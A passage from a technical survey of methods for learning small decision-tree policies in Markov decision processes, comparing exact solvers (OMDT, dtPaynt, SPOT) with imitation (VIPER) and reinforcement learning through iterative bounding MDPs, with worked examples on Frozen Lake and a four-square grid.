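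$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}x_{s,a}R(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x_{s,a}=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x_{s',a'}\ \text{ for every } s.$$

Here $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s\mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving to $s$ after taking action $a'$ in $s'$. The constraint ensures that the agent acts in each state as often as it starts or arrives there.

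In the road-and-ledge example from the previous section, the policy that always goes right makes 9 discounted visits to the road and 1 to the ledge. Its return is $9\cdot0.9+1\cdot1=9.1$, as before. The policy that always goes left makes only about 4.7 visits to the road, because its first visit to the ledge ends the episode.

### Forcing the policy to be a tree

The tree has a fixed shape, and yes-or-no variables describe everything else about it. $b_{m,j,k}$ is 1 if node $m$ tests feature $j$ against its $k$-th possible threshold, and $c_{t,a}$ is 1 if leaf $t$ takes action $a$. For each state, $d_{s,m}$ is 0 if the state goes left at node $m$ and 1 if it goes right, and $\pi_{s,a}$ is 1 if the policy takes action $a$ there. The constraints are:

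$$\sum_{j,k}b_{m,j,k}=1,\qquad \sum_a c_{t,a}=1,\qquad \sum_a \pi_{s,a}=1,$$

$$d_{s,m}=\sum_{j,k}\mathrm{side}(s,j,k)\,b_{m,j,k},$$

$$\pi_{s,a}\ \ge\ c_{t,a}-\sum_{m\in A_l(t)}d_{s,m}-\sum_{m\in A_r(t)}(1-d_{s,m}),$$

$$x_{s,a}\le M\,\pi_{s,a}.$$

The first line assigns one test to each node and one action to each leaf and each state. In the second line, $\mathrm{side}(s,j,k)$ is a precomputed table of which side of each threshold each state lies on.

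The third line connects leaves to states. $A_l(t)$ and $A_r(t)$ are the sets of nodes above leaf $t$ where the path to the leaf turns left and right, respectively, and the two sums count the nodes where state $s$ turns the other way. If the state reaches the leaf, both sums are zero and the line reduces to $\pi_{s,a}\ge c_{t,a}$, so the policy must take the leaf's action. If any turn differs, the right-hand side is zero or less, and the constraint has no effect.

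The last line makes the visit counts consistent with the tree. An action the tree doesn't choose gets no visits, and one it chooses can get up to $M=1/(1-\gamma)$, the most any state can receive.

### How the solver proves that no tree is better

Yes-or-no variables make this a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial solvers such as Gurobi handle by branch and bound. The solver first lets these variables take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program that is easy to solve. The optimum of that program is at least as high as the return of any real tree.

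For the one-leaf tree on the road and the ledge, where $M=10$, the solver may set the leaf to 0.9 "left" and 0.1 "right". This permits up to nine left moves and one right move in each state, exactly enough to go left on all nine road visits and right on the one ledge visit. The return of this fictitious leaf is 10, a valid upper bound that no actual one-leaf tree reaches. The solver then splits the problem into two branches, one with the leaf fixed to "left", which returns 4.7, and one with it fixed to "right", which returns 9.1. There are no other cases, so 9.1 is the optimum.

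With more nodes, the solver can discard a branch once its upper bound falls below the return of a tree already found. The highest bound among the remaining branches limits the return of any tree, even if the solver stops early. Vos and Verwer count a tree as optimal when its return is within 0.01% of that limit.

### Thirteen problems at depth 3

Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 MDPs. They solved each MDP exactly and gave VIPER the optimal policy and its Q-values as a teacher, so a badly trained network cannot explain a poor result. Each method had up to two hours on one processor core, and trees could have at most eight leaves. The table scales returns so that random actions score 0 and the unrestricted optimal policy scores 1. Scores are averages of three runs.

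| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT | OMDT proved optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Frozen Lake 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
| Frozen Lake 8×8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | yes |
| Frozen Lake 12×12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| System administrator 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.92 | no |
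| System administrator 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 | no |
| System administrator, tree network | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 | no |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | no |
| Traffic intersection | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | yes |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |

OMDT did better on eight problems, VIPER did better on two, and they tied on three. For the seven problems with a proof, the difference between the two scores is the imitation gap. It is zero for 3D navigation, blackjack and inventory management, 0.02 for the traffic intersection, 0.12 and 0.29 for the two smaller lakes, and 0.66 for XOR. On these seven, the best tree scored at most 0.05 below the unrestricted policy, so requiring a small tree lowered the score very little, while copying sometimes lowered it a lot.

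Without a proof of optimality, OMDT's score is only a lower limit on what a depth-3 tree can do. On tic-tac-toe, for example, VIPER reached 0.80 in 21 seconds, while the solver had reached 0.43 after two hours. In Vos and Verwer's appendix, OMDT found a depth-2 tree scoring 0.61 in the same time, and any depth-2 tree is also available at depth 3. The solver hadn't got far enough in a program with 61,239 variables. VIPER's other win, on the second system-administrator task, was by 0.01, about the size of the error.

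After five minutes, OMDT was still behind VIPER's final score on seven of the 13 problems, but VIPER took more than half an hour on most of them.

### The 12×12 lake

In Frozen Lake, the agent starts in the top left corner of an icy grid and has to reach a goal square without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so a move goes in the intended direction a third of the time and to each side a third of the time, but never backwards. The safest way past a hole is therefore to push directly away from it and wait for a sideways slip in a useful direction. Neighbouring squares may need quite different actions, so an optimal policy can be intricate. A depth-3 tree has to approximate it with seven tests on row and column.

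Over 10,000 runs on the 12×12 map, the unrestricted optimal policy reached the goal 92% of the time, OMDT's tree 66% and VIPER's tree 11%. The solver did not finish proving that OMDT's tree was optimal, so the best depth-3 tree may do better than 66%.

Vos and Verwer plotted the paths to find out why the copied tree failed. The teacher often travels through the right-hand part of the grid, and VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves to reproduce the teacher's moves there. VIPER's tree almost never gets that far, because it has too few leaves for the left-hand part and falls into the holes there. OMDT's tree covers the squares that its own path crosses. VIPER's weighting may have added to the problem, because a fall near the goal reduces the teacher's discounted return more than a fall near the start.

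The appendix gives normalised returns on this map for other depths:

| Depth | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The solver proved its depth-2 tree optimal in about six minutes, so the imitation gap at that depth is known to be only 0.04. At depth 3 the gap is at least 0.49. The extra leaves made the copy worse, which could hardly happen if VIPER had used them to increase return. Anyone using VIPER should therefore at least train trees of several sizes and test each one.

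### Is the flaw in imitation itself?

Vos and Verwer call this an inherent problem of imitation learning, which more runtime will not solve. The claim about runtime is well founded because, as the previous section explained, the weighted disagreement with the teacher cannot fall below a certain level when the tree is too small. It is less clear whether the whole gap in the table is due to imitation.

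XOR is the clearest counterexample, even though its gap is the largest of the seven. Each state is a random point in a square, and the right action depends on whether exactly one of its two coordinates rounds up to 1. The next state is random whatever the agent does, so there is no region that the student fails to reach. A depth-2 tree is optimal, so the student class contains a perfect copy of the teacher, yet VIPER scored only 0.13 at depth 2. The gap arises because CART picks one test at a time. Splitting on either coordinate alone leaves both halves with about as many "0" labels as "1" labels, so the correct first test looks useless. Replacing CART with an exact classification-tree solver would presumably close this gap without changing the imitation objective.

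Larger trees also help, though not on every problem. At depth 4, VIPER matched OMDT on six problems, came within 0.03 on the 8×8 lake, and was slightly ahead on three where the solver ran out of time. Its score on XOR rose to 0.90. Large gaps remained only on the 12×12 lake and the tiger's pursuit of the antelope, at 0.23 against 0.64. In Vos and Verwer's 2024 paper, VIPER and a gradient-based method for trees performed about equally with 128 leaves. With smaller trees, the better method depended on the task: VIPER did better on a pendulum with 8 and 16 leaves, and the gradient method did better on cart-pole swing-up with 16 or more. However, a tree with 128 leaves is no longer easy to read, so making it that large sacrifices the interpretability that was the reason for using a tree.

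A third possibility is to change the teacher. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that the loss depends on the teacher as well as on the student class. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a slippery maze whose optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average. The smallest tree for that policy has depth 4. A depth-2 tree takes 13.3 steps by avoiding an awkward staircase of walls, where its moves are poor. A depth-2 student would do much better copying this second policy than copying the optimal one badly.

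Many MDPs have several optimal policies, which can need trees of different sizes, and a standard solver returns whichever it happens to find. Andriushchenko and colleagues found optimal policies that fit in a depth-2 tree on problems where the policy from Storm, a widely used program for analysing probabilistic models, did not fit even in a depth-5 tree.

Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, use this freedom when copying a policy. Their tool gives the tree learner a set of acceptable actions for each state instead of just one, and leaves out states where the choice has no effect. However, accepting every optimal action could produce a policy that never reaches the goal. Suppose two neighbouring states each offer one move to the goal and one move to the other state. All four moves are optimal in the sense that the goal remains reachable with certainty, but a policy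 could go back and forth between the two states forever. The tool therefore accepts an optimal action only if it has some chance of bringing the agent closer to the goal.

In an example from Kinská and colleagues, a robot crosses a hillside with obstacles and has a 10% chance of sliding south at each move. A tree that copies one optimal policy exactly has 33 nodes, counting leaves. Removing irrelevant states and making similar reductions cuts it to 21 nodes with no loss. When they allowed the chance of success to fall by 0.001, five nodes were enough. With that tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, right to the far edge, then down. Their tool calculates the finished tree's exact value before accepting it, which plain imitation does not do.

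One can also train the teacher to suit the student. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) subtracts a penalty from the teacher's reward when its actions differ from those of a stand-in for the student. The student in that paper is a robot controller that observes less than its teacher, rather than a small tree, but the same penalty could in principle keep a teacher out of the right-hand side of the lake.

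Imitation can therefore work with a small student if the teacher's behaviour fits the student's class, but such a teacher is hard to find. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) explains why one can't just simplify the unrestricted optimum. Once the later decisions have to be trees, the best earlier decision may change too, so the original policy is no longer the right one to fit. The ideal teacher for a depth-3 tree is the best depth-3 tree, but anyone who already has that tree doesn't need to train a student. Vos and Verwer's argument holds against copying a fixed teacher trained without regard to the student, which is how most people use VIPER, but not against every use of a teacher.

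A copied tree can also be a useful starting point for search. Andriushchenko and colleagues took a large tree that reproduced an optimal policy for a network protocol with 1.5 million states, then repeatedly searched for smaller branches to replace its own, scoring the candidates by return. The tree shrank from 236 tests to 22, and its normalised return stayed at 0.99. A follow-up, *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (2025), develops this into a full method for problems far too large for exact tree solvers.

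### SPOT: evaluate, fit, repeat

Exact solving quickly becomes slow. On the 8×8 lake, OMDT took 2, 9, 98 and 3,134 seconds to prove its trees optimal at depths 1 to 4. For tic-tac-toe, the solver needed about 50 minutes to prove the best tree with a single test. The exact search in *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) needs no table of transition probabilities, but it works only for deterministic systems.

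Andriushchenko and colleagues' solver, dtPaynt, gets its bounds differently. It takes a family of trees and computes the best policy that may use, in each state, any action that some tree in the family would take there. No tree in the family can beat that policy. If the policy is no better than the best tree found so far, dtPaynt discards the family. Otherwise, it checks whether the policy fits in a tree and, if not, splits the family. In 20-minute runs on 21 models, dtPaynt and OMDT did about equally well on the small models, with OMDT slightly ahead on the 12×12 lake. OMDT was never ahead on the larger ones. Both solvers usually ran out of time before finishing a proof of optimality. Kinská and colleagues report that dtPaynt also timed out on most of their benchmarks, nearly all of which had at least 40,000 states.

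SPOT, the 2025 method by Xiong and colleagues, gives up solving the whole problem at once. In OMDT, the visit count of every state depends on the counts of the others, so the solver cannot divide the work. SPOT starts from a random tree $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and computes the value of every state under it. It then holds those values fixed and fits a new tree:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sum_{s}\Phi(s)\,Q^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,\pi(s)),$$

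where $\Phi(s)$ is the discounted number of visits that the old tree makes to state $s$. SPOT evaluates the new tree, repeats both steps, and finally returns the best tree of the run. The fitting step resembles VIPER's, because both weight each state by what a wrong action would cost. But the Q-values now belong to the current tree and not to a stronger teacher who will take over after a mistake. A region that the tree never visits has a weight of zero.

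With the values fixed, the states affect one another only through the tree they share. SPOT's branch-and-bound search therefore branches only on the tree's tests and leaf actions, whose number doesn't grow with the number of states. It computes an upper bound by choosing the best remaining tree separately for each state. To do this, it only has to list the leaves each state could reach and take the best Q-value among them, and the work can be split across several processors.

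SPOT's search is much faster than Gurobi at the fitting step. On a model of the FireWire protocol with 4,093 states, Gurobi took 11,528 seconds for one step at depth 3, and SPOT's search on ten cores took 16. On a network model with 7,958 states, Gurobi had not finished after 14,800 seconds, while SPOT's search took 43. Neither method finished on tic-tac-toe or the tiger. These times compare two ways of solving a single step within SPOT, so they don't show how much sooner SPOT finds a good tree than OMDT does.

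The returns are a better guide to that. With an hour each on nine MDPs, SPOT did better than OMDT on five at depth 3 and on seven at depth 4. Some of the differences are tiny, but at depth 4 SPOT scored 0.92 against OMDT's 0.80 on the tiger task and 0.64 against −0.01 on FireWire. Starting SPOT from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes raised its depth-3 score on FireWire from −0.01 to 0.64 but lowered its score on the tiger task from 0.84 to 0.65. Xiong and colleagues also list percentage gains of up to 6,517%, which mean little because the baselines are close to zero. One gain of 6,101% took the score from 0.0002 to 0.0148 on a scale where 1 is optimal. Their tic-tac-toe scores, around −1.01 for both methods at depth 3, don't match the 0.43 and 0.80 that Vos and Verwer reported, so the two papers must have set up or scaled that problem differently.

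### Best at every step, but not overall

Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT converges to the optimal policy if the tree class can represent one and every state has a positive weight. The first condition fails in the cases that matter most here, such as the 12×12 lake, where the tree is too small to represent the optimal policy.

Even with both conditions met, SPOT can get stuck. For example, an episode might start in a hall with probability 0.9 and in a vault with probability 0.1. In the hall, going left earns 1 and ends the episode, while going right earns nothing and leads to the vault. In the vault, going right earns 3 and going left earns nothing, and either move ends the episode. With a discount of 0.9, always going right returns $0.9\cdot2.7+0.1\cdot3=2.73$, and no policy of any kind does better. Always going left returns 0.9.

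Now suppose the class is one-leaf trees and SPOT starts from "always left". Under that policy the vault is worth nothing, so going right in the hall also appears to be worth nothing. The fitting objective is $0.9\cdot1+0.1\cdot0=0.9$ for "left" and $0.9\cdot0+0.1\cdot3=0.3$ for "right", so SPOT keeps "left" at this and every later step. Although it solves each step exactly, the resulting policy earns a third of the best return. To improve, SPOT would first have to move to "left in the hall, right in the vault", which would make the vault valuable and the next step easy, but a one-leaf tree cannot represent that policy. Xiong and colleagues' proof assumes that the trees can represent every such intermediate policy, which is a stronger condition than the one they state.

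Earlier theory is consistent with this. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that stepwise improvement ends near the optimum if, for every policy in the class, the class also contains a policy nearly equivalent to its greedy improvement. Small trees often don't meet this condition. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) studies policies that must treat all states in a group alike, as a tree does with the states in a leaf, and notes that gradient methods on them may stop at a local maximum or a saddle point.

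SPOT's experiments also depart from its theory. Xiong and colleagues set all the weights $\Phi(s)$ to 1, stopped each fitting step after five minutes, and let each step change only a random half of the tree's parameters on average. Equal weights would free SPOT from the trap above, though not from a version with four halls that all lead to the same vault. They also mixed random actions into the evaluation, most heavily in the early rounds, which would give the vault some value and may let SPOT escape. None of these changes provides a guarantee. SPOT's bounds apply to the fitting step, not the return, so they don't limit how far its final tree is from the best one, whereas OMDT's bound does, even after a timeout.

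## A four-state grid world: learning a tree from reward alone

OMDT and SPOT both need a complete model of the MDP, which an agent that learns from reward doesn't have. In their 2026 paper on the limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees, Kohler and colleagues ask whether such an agent can find a good tree at all. They use a problem small enough to work out the answer by hand.

The world is a grid of two by two squares, with $x$ increasing to the right and $y$ increasing upwards. The goal is the bottom right square, at $(1.5, 0.5)$. The agent starts in any of the four squares with equal probability and can move in four directions. Once it reaches the goal it stays there, and every move it makes there earns 1. All other moves earn nothing. The discount factor is 0.99. A tree with one test solves the task:

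```
x ≤ 1 ?
├─ yes:  move right
└─ no:   move down
```

From the top left, this policy goes right and then down, and no policy reaches the goal sooner. The returns are 100 from the goal, 99 from each of the two squares beside it and 98.01 from the top left, for an average of 99.0. To learn the tree, the agent has to find one test and two moves.

### Questions as actions

Ordinary gradient training cannot choose which feature to test, as the first section explained. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) made that choice learnable by an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. They wrap the original problem, the base MDP, in a larger one, the iterative bounding MDP (IBMDP). In an IBMDP, the agent can either take a base action, here a move, or ask whether some feature is at or below some threshold. Asking does not change the base MDP's state and earns a fixed reward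 $\zeta$.

The agent's knowledge consists of a lower and an upper bound for each feature. At first these span the whole range, so on the grid they are 0 to 2 for both $x$ and $y$. Asking whether feature $s_j$ is at most $v$ tightens one of them:

$$U_j\leftarrow\min(U_j,v)\ \text{ if } s_j\le v,\qquad L_j\leftarrow\max(L_j,v)\ \text{ if } s_j>v.$$

A base action has its usual effect and reward, and it also resets every bound to the full range. Each new decision therefore starts at the root of a tree, with no information about the state. The questions are the tree's internal nodes and the base actions are its leaves.

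The value of $\zeta$ controls the size of the tree. Topin and colleagues mostly use a small penalty of −0.01 per question, and they give questions a separate discount factor, which they can set to 1 so that asking takes no time. Kohler and colleagues use a single discount factor. On their grid, a question takes up a time step, and an agent that asks one in the goal misses the reward of 1 that a move would have earned. To make asking worthwhile, they reward each question with a $\zeta$ between 0 and 1.

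### One episode and its tree

Suppose $\zeta=0.5$ and the agent starts in the top left square, with a policy that asks about $x$ before each move:

| Step | True square | Bounds on $x$ | Bounds on $y$ | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | top left | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | ask: $x\le1$? | 0.5 |
| 1 | top left | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | move right | 0 |
| 2 | top right | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | ask: $x\le1$? | 0.5 |
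| 3 | top right | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | move down | 0 |
| 4 | goal | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | ask: $x\le1$? | 0.5 |
| 5 | goal | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | move down | 1 |

The last two steps then repeat forever.

Extracting the tree takes no further interaction with the grid. Topin and colleagues' procedure looks up the policy's action for the full bounds. Here that is the question about $x$, so it becomes the root. The procedure then writes down the two sets of bounds that the answer could produce and looks up the action for each. It finds "right" for 0 to 1 and "down" for 1 to 2. Both are moves, so both become leaves and the tree is finished. If one of them had been another question, the procedure would have carried on below it. (A policy that only ever asks questions has no finite tree.)

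The tree and the policy express the same rule. A neural network can therefore do the learning, and the tree can then replace it exactly, which is an advantage over distillation.

### What the agent must not see

The extraction works only if the policy chooses its action from the bounds alone. The full state of an IBMDP also contains the true coordinates, and an agent that could see them would have no reason to take information-gathering actions. It would go straight to the goal, then collect 1 at every step, earning 99.0 on average, and its policy could depend on the coordinates in any way.

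Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, give two further conditions. The policy may not remember earlier bounds, because a tree starts every decision at its root, with no record of the leaf it reached last time. It must also be deterministic, because each node of a tree contains one fixed test or action.

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent sees only an incomplete observation of the true state. Agents in POMDPs normally make up for the missing information by remembering what they have seen. The tree-learning agent isn't allowed to, so it needs a memoryless policy. Kohler and colleagues' main theoretical point is that learning a tree through an IBMDP means searching for the best deterministic memoryless policy in a POMDP, a connection Topin and colleagues had not made.

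Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, even when the transitions and rewards are known. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With $|O|$ observations and $|A|$ actions, there are $|A|^{|O|}$ policies to consider.

The grid, though, has few enough policies that a computer could score them all. The agent can ask two questions, $x\le1$ and $y\le1$, so each feature has three possible pairs of bounds and there are nine observations. At each observation the agent chooses one of four moves or two questions, which gives $6^9$ policies, about ten million. If an algorithm fails here, NP-hardness can't be the reason, so one has to look at how the algorithm learns.

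### What the policies are worth

Let $V_g$ be the depth-1 tree's return when it starts in the goal. It asks, moves, asks and moves forever, so

$$V_g=\zeta+\gamma+\gamma^2V_g=\frac{\zeta+\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}=\frac{1.49}{0.0199}\approx74.9.$$

From either square next to the goal, the tree earns one payment for asking, then nothing for the move, then $V_g$ two steps late. That comes to $0.5+0.9801\cdot74.9\approx73.9$. Another round of the same gives 72.9 from the top left. The average over the four starts is

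$$J=\frac{4\zeta+\gamma+2\gamma^3+\gamma^5}{4(1-\gamma^2)}\approx73.9.$$

A constant action does much worse. An agent that always moves right earns 100 from the goal and 99 from the bottom left, but from the two upper squares it ends up pressed against the right-hand wall and earns nothing. Its average is $199/4=49.75$. The same calculation for other policies gives:

| Policy | Return at $\zeta=0.5$ |
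|---|---|
| Toss a coin between right and down, never ask | 98.3 |
| Depth-1 tree | 73.9 |
| Tree that also asks about $y$ when $x\le1$ | 73.7 |
| Tree that asks both questions every time | 65.5 |
| Ask forever, never move | 50 |
| Always move right, or always down | 49.75 |

The coin-tossing policy scores far higher than any tree. It reaches the goal by chance within a few steps and then earns 1 at every step, while the depth-1 tree spends half its steps testing a feature, for a reward of 0.5 each time. This is a known feature of hidden-state problems. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) constructs a problem with two indistinguishable states in which the best random policy beats the best deterministic one by an arbitrarily large margin. Kohler and colleagues rule out random policies because there is no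 settled way to interpret them, but a policy-gradient algorithm adjusts action probabilities and will tend to move towards the coin-tossing policy. Making that policy deterministic by always choosing its more likely action then gives a policy that takes the same action at every step.

Singh and colleagues also proved that there may be no policy that is best for every observation at once. Similarly, the depth-1 tree here is better on average than "always down", but starting from the top right square it is worth only 73.9, while "always down" is worth 99.

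Much of this depends on counting the time spent on questions, which discounts later rewards. With Topin and colleagues' separate discount factor for questions set to 1 and their penalty of −0.01, the depth-1 tree would be worth about 98.0, almost the same as the coin toss, and a constant action would still be worth 49.75. The best tree would then be worth about 48 more than a constant action, compared with 24 more in Kohler and colleagues' version.

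### Collapse to a single move

Kohler and colleagues trained tabular algorithms, which store one number per observation and action, to rule out neural networks as a cause of failure. They used Q-learning, the similar algorithm Sarsa, and a policy-gradient method, with 100 runs at each of 100 values of $\zeta$ between 0 and 1. The depth-1 tree is the best deterministic policy over almost all of that range, but none of the algorithms found it often. The most common result was a tree with no tests, and at $\zeta=0.5$ nearly every Q-learning run produced such a tree. When $\zeta$ was between 1 and 2, where asking forever is the best policy, all of the algorithms learned that policy.

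The update rule of Q-learning explains a good deal of this. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate $Q(o,a)$ towards the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(o',a'),$$

where $o'$ is the next observation. After a move, $o'$ is always the full bounds, whichever square the agent has landed in. Take an agent in the top right square. Moving down reaches the goal and moving left does not, yet both moves earn 0 and lead to the same observation, so both have the same target. The information that one of them worked never enters the calculation. Topin and colleagues had noticed this in 2021 and changed the target for that reason.

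One can take this further with a theorem of Singh and colleagues, which says what Q-learning converges to when the state is hidden and the agent explores by a fixed random rule. On the grid, with episodes that restart, it gives every move $a$ the value

$$Q(o,a)=P(\text{goal}\mid o)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(o_0,a'),$$

where $o_0$ is the full bounds. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $a$, so all four directions tie. All that is left to decide is whether to move or to ask. Let $p$ be the share of decisions that begin in the goal. Moving at once is then worth $M=p+\gamma M$, or $p/(1-\gamma)$. Asking once and then moving is worth $\zeta+\gamma M$, which is less than $M$ whenever $p>\zeta$. Since the agent cannot leave the goal, $p$ is high in any long episode. The algorithm should therefore settle on moving immediately in an arbitrary direction, which is a tree with no tests. The real runs changed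 their exploration as they learned, so this is a simplification, but it predicts the collapse fairly well.

To measure the difficulty, Kohler and colleagues fixed $\zeta$ at 0.5 and ran Q-learning on three versions of the task with 192 combinations of settings, ten runs of a million steps each. About half the runs found the optimal policy on the plain grid and on the IBMDP with the true coordinates visible. With only the bounds visible, 3% did. A 50% success rate is low for a world with four squares and shows that many of the settings were bad, so only the drop from 50% to 3% reflects the effect of hidden state.

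### Hidden information during training

The bounds have to be the policy's only input once it is deployed, but nothing prevents the training program from looking at the true state. Algorithms that use it in this way are called asymmetric. Asymmetric Q-learning keeps two tables. One, $U$, takes the true state and the bounds, and the other, $Q$, takes only the bounds. Both move towards the target

$$r+\gamma\,U\big(x',\arg\max_{a'}Q(o',a')\big),$$

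in which $x'$ is the next full state. Moving down from the top right now gets credit for reaching the goal. The policy comes from $Q$ alone, so the extraction still works. Topin and colleagues' method used the same device with neural networks, under the name "omniscient Q-function".

Asymmetric Q-learning and Sarsa found the depth-1 tree more often than the ordinary versions throughout the range of $\zeta$, but still not reliably. Even with correct targets, each entry of $Q$ is an average over the squares where the agent might be, and the mix of squares depends on the policy. If the agent changes its choice for one observation, it spends its time in different squares, which changes the correct values for the other observations.

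However, these success rates are averages over good and bad settings. With the best settings for each algorithm, listed in an appendix to the paper, asymmetric Q-learning and asymmetric Sarsa succeeded in all ten runs, and the policy-gradient method succeeded in four. Choosing the best of 768 combinations based on ten runs each slightly overstates the best one's success rate. Still, a tuned asymmetric method can clearly solve the task, and tuning doesn't require knowing the solution in advance, because anyone can measure a tree's return.

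Older evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning can work despite hidden state. *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy* (Loch and Singh, 1998) points out that the hardness results concern the worst case and that the negative results for Q-learning concern versions without eligibility traces. A trace is a fading record of recent actions that lets a reward update all of them directly, without passing through the estimates in between. Loch and Singh ran Sarsa with traces on four standard hidden-state problems, and each time it found the best memoryless policy or a very good one. On a maze with 30 distinct observations, and so about $10^{18}$ possible policies, it matched the policy that Littman had found by a computationally intensive exhaustive method. Its routes took 416 steps in total, against 404 for an agent that always knows where it is.

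Kohler and colleagues got the 3% with traces included in their search over settings. The difference probably lies in the observations. In Loch and Singh's maze, the agent sees the walls around it after every move, which tells it roughly where it is, while an agent in an IBMDP gets no information about its position after a move until it queries for it.

### Classification, where nothing carries over

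Kohler and colleagues looked for a case where the hidden state does no harm and found one in ordinary classification. The states are now four data points, the actions are two labels, and a correct label earns a reward of 1. The next data point is drawn at random, regardless of the agent's answer. The best tree again has one test, $x\le1$.

The true data point is still hidden, but the bounds now contain all the relevant information. If two points satisfy the current bounds, each has probability one half, regardless of the agent's policy or past. One can therefore rewrite the task as an ordinary MDP whose states are the bounds. This also removes the flaw in the Q-learning target, because the situation after each label is now the same. With 200 values of $\zeta$ from 0 to 1, the plain algorithms consistently found the optimal trees.

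Together with the earlier runs, this is decent evidence that hidden state causes the trouble. Q-learning can handle either hidden state or actions with lasting consequences, but it fails when a problem has both. Actions have lasting consequences in nearly every control problem worth solving with a tree.

Approximation with neural networks is another obstacle, even when the hidden state is harmless in theory. In a 2023 study, Kohler and colleagues tested neural-network versions of two asymmetric algorithms on seven classification tasks, each with 16 data points that a depth-2 tree classifies perfectly. Neither algorithm found the best tree consistently in five runs per task. The researchers then replaced parts of an exact version of the algorithm with approximations, and traced most of the failure to approximating the Q-function or the policy.

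### Cart-pole: a replication that fell short

Topin and colleagues had reported much better results in 2021. They used trees of depth 2 on the version of cart-pole that stops after 200 steps. Their method averaged 198.7 with a deep Q-network, 199.3 with the policy-gradient algorithm PPO and 200 with a method that estimates Q-values from similar past cases. VIPER also scored 200.

Kohler and colleagues tried to reproduce the first two, with 20 runs for each combination of settings. The best combination averaged 53 for the deep Q-network and 139 for PPO. The top trees scored 160 and 175, but the most common ones scored about 10 because they repeated one push or one test forever, the same collapse as on the grid. Imitation did much better under the same conditions. Trees that copied a network with DAgger or VIPER were nearly alike from run to run. A typical one scored 185 and the best scored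 200. The best tree tests the pole's angular velocity and then its angle, like the tree that Custode and Iacca evolved.

The replication did not match the original setup exactly. Topin and colleagues trained their deep Q-network for a million episodes, while Kohler and colleagues trained theirs for a million steps, which is possibly a hundred times less experience. Kohler and colleagues' ordinary deep Q-network also had trouble with cart-pole, so part of that failure is unrelated to trees. The PPO result is harder to attribute to short training, because Kohler and colleagues used 4 million steps and the original used at most 3.2 million. The way each team enforced the depth limit may also matter. Topin and colleagues describe blocking further questions once the agent reaches its limit. Kohler and colleagues penalized extra questions or ended the episode, because blocking them doesn't fit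 the standard definition of an MDP. Both of these discourage an agent early in training from asking any questions. Without the original code, it is hard to conclude more than that the method is fragile.

The 2021 paper also contains the best argument for persisting with learning from reward. In a driving task called PotholeWorld, two of three lanes have potholes, and the third is safe but gives 10% less reward. Only a large tree can weave between the potholes. When Topin and colleagues limited the depth, their method learned to stay in the safe lane wherever the tree was too shallow to dodge. VIPER still copied a teacher that weaves, so its trees drove into the potholes. This is the same imitation gap as in the 12×12 lake, and learning from reward closed it.

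### Copying a teacher on the same grid

Imitation can also go wrong on the four squares, even when the teacher plays optimally. All four moves are equally good in the goal, so the teacher's choice there is arbitrary. If it moves left, its policy uses three actions (right, down and left), which a depth-1 tree cannot copy because it has only two leaves.

The copied tree is then likely to go right when $x\le1$ and left otherwise, because the teacher spends most of its time in the goal, where it produces most of the table's entries as "left". An agent that follows this tree from the top right square keeps moving left and then right, and never reaches the goal. With no penalty for questions, the tree's return is 49.75, the same as for a constant action, while its teacher's is 99.0.

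Kohler and colleagues trained 100 teachers by Q-learning for up to 10,000 steps. All of them became optimal, regardless of how they broke ties between equally valued actions. Teachers that chose the first tied action in the program's list usually moved left in the goal, and fewer of the trees VIPER learned from them were optimal. When teachers broke ties at random, VIPER almost always produced the optimal tree. The tie-breaking rule can therefore affect whether the student reaches the goal, even though it does not change the teacher's return.

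In principle, VIPER should avoid this problem, because every move from the goal is equally good and exact Q-values would give that square a weight of zero. The learned Q-values were probably uneven enough to give it some weight. The problem is easy to fix by breaking ties at random, or by giving the tree learner every acceptable action for each state, as Kinská and colleagues' tool does. The collapse under direct learning has no such simple fix.

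### Should researchers give up on it?

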